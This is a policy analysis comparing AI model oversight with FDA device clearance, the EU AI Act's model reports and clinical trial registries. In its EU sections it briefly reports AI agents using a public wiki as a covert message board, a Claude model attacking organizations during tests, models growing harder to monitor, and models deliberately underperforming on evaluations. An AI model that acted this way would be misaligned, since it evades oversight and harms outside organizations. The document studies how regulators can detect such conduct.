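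Accurate software may still fail to help patients, for instance if doctors ignore its warnings. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for evidence on whether cleared devices help patients, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. Just three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on public links and databases, so it probably missed some studies, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the conclusion that such trials are rare.

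### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single device could contribute many. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

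Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. This could be partly because most AI devices were only a few years old and had not had time for a late recall. But the pattern remained in estimates of first recalls that allow for short follow-up. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. A fault that appears so soon was probably present when the FDA reviewed the device, and a longer trial in hospitals might have exposed it.

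The researchers then sorted devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Each estimate adjusts for the other factor, for medical specialty and for whether the device was cleared before 2020.

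The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show that skipping validation causes recalls. It also did not adjust for whether a device was software alone or included hardware. If a manufacturer recalls a scanner that contains AI because of a faulty lock or an overheating part, that counts as a recall of an AI device. Hardware recalls could also explain much of the link between public companies and recalls. GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, which are publicly traded and make scanners, have more AI authorizations in radiology than any other company. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly. That is possible, but their data cannot separate this effect from the effect of selling more machines.

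Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took hardware into account in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjustment, recalls over time still occurred at about 4.5 times the rate among the combined devices (hazard ratio, 95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7).

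The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, shows how much a regulator could learn from a missing study. It compares how common each answer was among recalled devices and among the others.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Likelihood ratio for a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 0.5 |
| Reported as not done | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 1.7 |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 1.6 |

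Leaving the study information blank was about as bad a sign for recalls as stating that no study had been done. This supports treating an empty evaluation field in an AI developer's filing as a warning, but only a mild one, since 93% of the devices with a blank had no recall.

The warning also weakens after adjustment. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the hazard of devices with a study, but the credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after devices went on sale. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, that adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true association is probably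 weaker than the 2025 study suggests, but it is too early to conclude that there is none.

Neither study measures how often the AI itself was dangerous. Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls in their sample might have involved the AI. Companies can also correct software through ordinary updates not labeled as recalls, and Lee and colleagues had to exclude those updates.

### Approving updates in advance

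The FDA's system assumes that a device will stay largely the same after clearance, but developers expect to keep retraining AI software. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain future changes when it first submits the device, and then make those changes without a new submission. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

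Suppose a program finds 90% of the nodules on a set of lung scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the program on images from new brands of scanner and release each new version that still finds at least 90% on a fixed test. If the company wants the program to detect broken ribs as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

With such a plan, the FDA learns in advance which changes to expect, which test the company will use and what result counts as passing. That is more than New York will learn about updates to AI models. The FDA can also judge the test before anyone knows whether the next version will pass, so the company cannot switch to an easier test after seeing a bad result.

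But the FDA does not review each new version before its release. It has to rely on the company to run the test properly, although plans can include requirements to notify the agency or change the label. If the pass mark allowed each version's nodule detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the last, ten updates could reduce the rate from 90% to 80% without a new submission. A fixed minimum of 90% would prevent this form of predicate creep within a single product.

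The first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress authorized them in 2022. Most manufacturers still don't use them. Plans appeared in the summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, and IntuitionLabs cites a count of 30 out of 295 for 2025. The FDA includes a plan in its definition of at least one type of device, radiology software that uses machine learning to take measurements from images (Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026)).

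A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresees. A company that retrains a nodule detector on more lung scans can roughly predict the result, but the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot predict which new abilities a round of training will produce.

### Dangers outside the intended use

In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The device has one stated task, to find and mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). Testers therefore know which images to collect, and they can measure how many abnormalities the software misses and how often it marks healthy tissue. Those error rates reveal a good deal about the harm it could do.

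The dangerous uses of a frontier model are ones its developer does not intend. New York requires developers to list a model's intended uses, and that list will not include uses such as making a nerve agent. A test based on the list would therefore leave out the abilities that worry regulators.

Average error rates are also less useful when someone is trying to cause harm, because an attacker searches for the one prompt that works. A test on a representative sample of X-rays gives a fair estimate of patients' risk because patients do not search for an image that will fool the software.

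A nodule detector becomes safer as it becomes more accurate, so its manufacturer reports a high score as evidence of safety. By contrast, a high score on a test of practical virology is evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon, even though it may also be good news for a vaccine researcher.

The FDA is starting to face part of this problem with devices that use generative AI. As of September 2026, it had not authorized any, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (The Medical Futurist, 2026). MedTech Dive explains that such devices may accept open-ended questions and perform several tasks, which makes the limits of their intended use harder to know. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes assessing the devices' competence in a way loosely modeled on the training of doctors. Developers would first test a device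 on benchmarks and then confirm in clinical settings that it works as intended.

The paper's risk scale rates software by how far it directs or takes action and by what happens if someone relies on an incorrect output. The scale suits a medical chatbot that might recommend the wrong dose, but not a model that helps with a biological weapon, because the danger there comes from correct output.

The FDA would evaluate the finished medical device, not the general-purpose model it runs on. The agency has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device manufacturers could cite with permission. It has also asked how manufacturers could detect updates to a model that another company controls, since an update could change how the device behaves. These files would help the FDA judge medical products. But a hospital chatbot could answer patients very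 well and be cleared even if its underlying model could help design a pathogen, because a review of the chatbot's intended use would give the FDA no reason to check for that ability.

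## The European Union's notifications and model reports

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products that use AI. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the models, can therefore ask about the model underneath a hospital chatbot without waiting for someone to review the chatbot.

### What developers file

A developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. This is the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros and noted that the Commission may update the threshold.

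The developer has two weeks to give notice after the model reaches the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. Developers can know before training ends that a model will reach it because they reserve computing power well in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The AI Office may therefore hear of a model before anyone can test it.

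The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, and the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months if there is new evidence. As with other computing thresholds, regulators learn little from the notice about which of the models above the threshold are dangerous. A developer may also argue that its model does not belong in the class. That argument could be more informative, because the developer would probably need test results to support it.

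Developers of all general-purpose models, including less powerful ones, must also keep technical documentation, for which the law firm Sidley describes a standard form. Companies based outside the EU must appoint a representative there who holds copies and deals with the AI Office, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Officials see these documents only if they ask for them. The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model.

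The EU's public database of high-risk AI systems covers products, not general-purpose models. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants. Under Annex VIII of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers submit their contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and whether it is on the market. The entry for a product that sorts job applications would be the same whether or not its underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

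In 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the requirement that companies register a system in the database when its use is on the Act's list but they have decided it is not high-risk. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed Parliament and the Council's decision to restore the duty in their negotiating positions. The duty gives officials a list of companies whose judgments they may want to check, although those judgments are still about products.

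### Dates and powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describe its new powers. The Commission can:

- demand documents and information
- test a model, or have others test it, and require access for this purpose
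- order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk
- restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. The Commission can also fine developers for false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, and for refusing access to a model. Before it restricts or recalls a model, the Commission normally holds talks with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

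The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Such a delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models (Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

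### The safety and security model report

The Act states only in general terms that developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into detailed commitments. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company complies with the Act. CSET called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

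A company that signs this chapter must finish a safety framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. Officials should therefore have the company's rules for testing about a week before the release.

The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The last column of this table is an assessment of whether each part would differ between a dangerous model and a safe one.

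| Part of the model report | Would a dangerous capability change it? |
|---|---|
| Design, training, abilities and tendencies, and how these differ from the company's other models | Yes, if the company describes the abilities frankly |
| Why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that judgment | The reasons might change, but not the conclusion |
| All relevant evaluation results, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation methods and comparisons with human performance | Yes, if the tests were hard enough |
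| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Yes |
| Estimates of the probability and severity of harm, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out | Yes |
| Safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures | Probably, since a more dangerous model needs stronger ones |
| Available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any | Yes, if outsiders tested the model |
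| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | Not for this model, but they may give warning about the next one |

A model report is much more informative than a name and address or the Chinese self-assessment. The company cannot leave the evaluation field empty, because the Code requires it to assess four risks for every model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. If a model broke into a bank during a test, that result would belong in the report even if nobody was harmed.

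The Code also has rules on elicitation, which the Chinese standard lacks. Testers must bring out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it tools. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly on the tests. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

The company's conclusion is the least informative part of a model report. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so every report on a released model should conclude that they are, and officials have to look at the evidence behind that conclusion.

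The random samples help officials detect faults in an evaluation. Suppose that a software fault ruined 20% of the runs in a hacking evaluation and lowered the model's score. Five random samples would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one ruined run. If the fault ruined only 5% of the runs, the chance would fall to 23%, and an official would need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples after it receives the report.

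The regulator can also ask for detailed descriptions of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards, and for records of the main decisions about risk. The company must keep the detailed descriptions for at least ten years after release. Unlike New York's public transparency reports, the model report goes to the regulator unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions.

### Updates and internal use

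A company must update the report if it has reason to believe its case for releasing the model no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer. A short round of training on hacking problems could therefore require an update, however little computation it used. If the company deliberately changes a released model, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

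The Code is weaker on models that a company keeps in-house. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but they must file a model report only when a model goes on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for months without filing a report on it. The company's report on an earlier model would have to describe its plans for the next six months, but only in general terms.

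### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. This resembles the American system for clearing medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones, but the Code requires a separate comparison for each risk. A model could qualify for reduced duties on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

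- It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its model report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

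The new model must then meet three more:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could lead to the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
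- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company decides whether its model qualifies, and explains why in the model report.

| Duty | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before release | Still applies |
| Send a model report | Still applies |
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | No longer applies for that risk |
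| Give independent evaluators free access after release | No longer applies for that risk |
| Update the report every six months | No longer applies if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the report where necessary | No longer applies |

The company therefore saves mainly on outside testing. It still has to run its own tests, compare the results with its risk limits and report them.

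The Code has safeguards that the American device system lacked. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped on the newer model. The company must also allow a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors.

Reference models from before July 2025 resemble the pre-1976 devices that started the American chains, because they qualify without an assessment under the Code. This is probably a smaller problem for AI. A model that does no better on dangerous tasks than one from early 2025 is weak by the standards of late 2026, and people have used the older model long enough for some of its dangers to emerge.

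### Five releases

Predicate creep could happen under the Code only if a model that had qualified by comparison could serve as the reference for the next one, and the text is unclear on whether it can. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. A loose reading would accept a model that completed every part that applied to it, even if an exemption removed the outside testing, while a strict reading would not. The rule for a reference model that loses its status supports the strict reading, because it requires the company to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full assessment.

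Suppose a company releases five models, A to E, and tests each on practical virology. Under its framework, the risk from a model that scores above 55 points is unacceptable without new safeguards. Outside specialists would get each model to score eight points higher than the company's own testers do, but the company does not correct for this. It also treats any increase of up to three points as minor.

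| Model | Company's score | Score specialists would get | Company's increase over the previous model | Company's increase over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 50 | – | – |
| B | 44 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 48 | 56 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 50 | 58 | 2 | 8 |

Under the loose reading, the company can compare each model with the previous one, and no increase exceeds two points. Outsiders test only Model A. Models D and E are over the limit, but the company's own scores for them, 48 and 50, look safe.

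On the strict reading, B qualifies by comparison with A. C is four points above A, so outside specialists have to test it, and they score it at 54. Since C has now had the full assessment, it becomes a reference model. D is only two points above C, so it qualifies and goes on sale without outside testing, although it is over the limit. The specialists test E and score it at 58, but by then the company has already released D.

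The strict reading therefore prevents a long chain, but it can still miss a model between two outside tests. The AI Office could close most of this gap by requiring an outside test whenever the last outside score was close to the limit.

The example requires several mistakes to happen at once. The outside test of A should have shown the company that its own testers were missing eight points, and the Code requires a safety margin for this kind of error. The AI Office would also receive all five reports. It would notice the steady rise in scores if somebody compared them, but it would not learn about the missing eight points on D from the company's figures.

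Large jumps in ability, such as the one in hacking from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, should not qualify. The rule will probably be most useful for smaller models and modest updates.

However, a short benchmark may not be able to detect a modest increase. Suppose that two models each answer 400 questions, with scores near 50%. If their errors are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about 7 points:

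1.96 × √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400) ≈ 0.07

The company would need about 19,000 questions to reduce the margin to one point, or fewer if it gave both models the same questions. The Code requires a "negligible" margin but does not give a figure.

A benchmark can also be too easy. If the reference model and the new one both score 99%, the new one may still be much better at harder tasks outside the benchmark. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this if the company replaces its tests quickly enough.

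### Who has signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta has not signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the chapter relevant to dangerous capabilities.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. The AI Office cannot count on Meta to send a model report in the Code's format, so it may have to use its own powers to request the same information.

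### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its new powers began. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. Cornelißen says there were more than 30 recipients. Most were companies that had not yet been in informal contact with the office. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other mainly covered copyright and transparency.

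The office treats full model reports as confidential, so outsiders can judge them only from any summaries the companies publish. More information is public about how it handles incidents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of July's Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

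On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

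In October, the Commission sent formal questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a report on the follow-up questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. A good model report should already contain some of this information, since the Code lists incidents and near misses as reasons for an update and covers whether people can still read a model's reasoning.

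In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. If it does not, the EU will have little power over models when developers first discover what those models can do.

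### Criticism of the Code

Industry complains that European rules cost too much and hold back local companies. *Open Letter EU AI Act*, whose signatories include the head of the German AI Association, called for a more proportionate law that would help Europe compete. The letter predates the Act's adoption, so it does not address the model report. The Code makes some concessions, such as letting small and medium-sized companies give less detail. For the largest developers, a month of testing and a long report probably cost little compared with training the model, although a delay could cost them more if a competitor releases first.

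Other critics think the system trusts developers too much. While the Code was still a draft, Benifei and Artigas (2025), two of the Act's negotiators, urged the Commission to reject any version that did not protect the public against systemic risks. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

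The Code's text supports this objection. The company sets the risk limits, decides whether the risk is acceptable, selects the outside evaluators and judges whether a new model is similar to an old one. It can even go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds no qualified ones, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, argues that the Code still gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt safer practices. That is plausible, because the company must put its evidence in writing for a regulator that can demand access to the model and fine the company for misleading answers.

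The AI Office's staffing partly determines how often it can check that evidence. Soares reports that the office had 145 employees in July 2026, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

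## Clinical trial registries

A regulator who reads a company's report on an AI model can see which tests the company reported, but cannot easily tell whether it chose those tests, or the scores that counted as alarming, after seeing the results. Drug trials have long had the same problem. Medicine's main remedy is the clinical trial registry, a public database in which researchers describe a trial before they know its results. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine.

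### Why researchers register trials

A company that tests its own drug has a reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes a lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a class of painkillers raised the risk of heart disease.

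Researchers can also mislead readers with a trial they do publish. A heart trial might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, each at several times. The primary outcome is the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. Pre-specification means choosing and recording that measure before anyone knows the results.

Suppose that researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes in a trial of a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is:

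1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the researchers can choose the primary outcome after the trial, they can report success for a useless drug 40% of the time. Even if a good drug always produced such a report, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5. If they name one outcome in advance, a useless drug succeeds only 2.5% of the time. With an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, the ratio for a success is then 0.80 ÷ 0.025, or 32. A reported success is therefore much stronger evidence that the drug works when the outcome was named in advance, even though the two published papers might look identical.

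| What the entry records | What it makes harder to do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the trial and the treatments compared | Inventing a hypothesis to fit the results |
| Primary and secondary outcomes, and when researchers will measure them | Promoting whichever outcome looks best |
| Planned number of participants | Stopping as soon as the numbers look good |
| Start date and expected completion date | Letting an unwelcome trial disappear |

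The registry keeps dated copies of earlier versions, so anyone can see when a researcher changed an entry.

Congress ordered the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov in 1997, and many major journals later refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. A 2007 law also required results to be posted on the site within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. The site listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but most fall outside this law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law exempts, for example, the earliest drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

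### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changed what readers learn. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

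| Result for the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

A difference this large is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0005). Unpublished trials are also a poor explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

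Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it applies two different rules to the same trials.

The rest of the comparison is weaker. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some possibilities. For instance, researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so the later drugs were not compared with active treatments more often. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute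 was directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials.

The earlier and later trials also measured different things. In the published list, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are easier to improve than survival. But the share of trials showing a benefit also fell among those that counted deaths or serious illness, from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

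A more awkward problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Most of these probably registered after they had begun. They may still have named their outcomes before anyone saw the results, which is what matters, but the institute's closer supervision could also explain some of the change. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change, but it probably caused part of it, since the arithmetic predicts a drop like this one when researchers can no longer choose among many outcomes.

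### Missing results

The duty to post results has worked less well. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due to report by September 16, 2019.

| Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted within the one-year limit | 1,722 | 40.9% |
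| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Trials run by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. The study checked only whether results had arrived, not whether they were accurate.

The most recent official figure, announced by the FDA in April 2026, is that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be covered had no results on the site. The fall from 36.2% may be a real improvement, but the two counts used different methods, and the law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. On March 30, the agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials with missing or unfinished submissions.

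Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on these rules, disagree in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026). They attribute most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The 2019 figures partly support them, because government agencies have no share price to protect and small sponsors have fewer staff to handle paperwork.

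When a trial's result is missing from a registry, doctors lose that evidence whatever the reason. The gap is a warning only if companies tend to hide bad results, and the same is true of an empty evaluation field in an AI developer's filing.

Some researchers have also avoided the deadline for disclosing results altogether by leaving finished trials marked as "ongoing" indefinitely, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. AI developers could do the same under a rule that required them to report once testing was complete.

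### Fines that nobody has paid

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day for missing results, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. That comes to about $5.5 million a year for one trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but found no record of any fines.

Little has changed since. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and can fine a sponsor that does not correct the problem within 30 days. By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, by Wicks and Clissold's count. As of July, the agency's table of formal notices listed no penalties (FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*). A campaign group had petitioned the FDA to publish the preliminary notices and impose fines. The agency agreed to publish the notices but refused the request for fines,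 citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

The FDA sent its latest noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The FDA's preference for "voluntary compliance" has some merit, because a reminder takes little effort and may be enough for a sponsor that forgot. But sponsors that want to hide a result have had little to fear for years. New York's penalties for AI developers will also fail to deter companies if they come to expect that the state won't collect them.

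Outsiders have done some of the checking instead. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from Oxford University, lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. It can do this because the registry is public and includes a completion date for each trial. Europe's model reports are confidential, so nobody outside the AI Office could build such a list from them.

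### Switched outcomes

A registry entry restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the researchers' pre-trial plan, or with the registry entry if no such plan was public. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

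Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke this rule. In 13 trials, researchers left out at least one primary outcome altogether. Across all the trials, they reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new.

These figures do not mean that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion. Many of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes, and the team did not judge whether any of them could harm patients. Other research suggests that switching outcomes often makes results look better. In a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that also covered the direction of the changes, the changes favored statistically significant results in half the trials.

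The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *JAMA* rejected every letter, and so did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, and few doctors will spend that long on it before they prescribe a drug.

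Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better objection, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes learn during a trial that they should have measured something else. But CONSORT already allows them to change outcomes if they report the change, so the objection does not justify leaving a change undisclosed.

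Registration also fails to hold researchers to their planned outcomes if they can choose among several versions or if they register too late. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, only 64% of which were registered in advance.

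### Declaring an AI test in advance

Trial registration informed readers when researchers committed to a test before they knew the result and outsiders could compare the plan with what followed. Where nobody made that comparison, or nobody acted on it, researchers could ignore their commitments.

An AI developer could make a similar commitment by declaring, before it tests a model, which test it will use, what score will count as dangerous, and what it will do if the model reaches that score. For example, it might declare that it will give the model 200 problems in practical virology, count a score above 55% as dangerous, and in that case delay the release until outside specialists have tested the model. If the model scores 61%, the developer cannot quietly raise the limit to 65% or switch to a test on which the model scores lower.

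In the earlier biology example, 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones produced an alarming result. Suppose now that the developer runs five such tests and reports only one, choosing a reassuring result if it has any. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model will give it at least one reassuring result 92% of the time:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

A safe model will almost always do so too. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.92, and the estimated probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 2% to about 1.8%. If the developer had declared a single test in advance, the same reassuring sentence would have lowered it to just under 1%.

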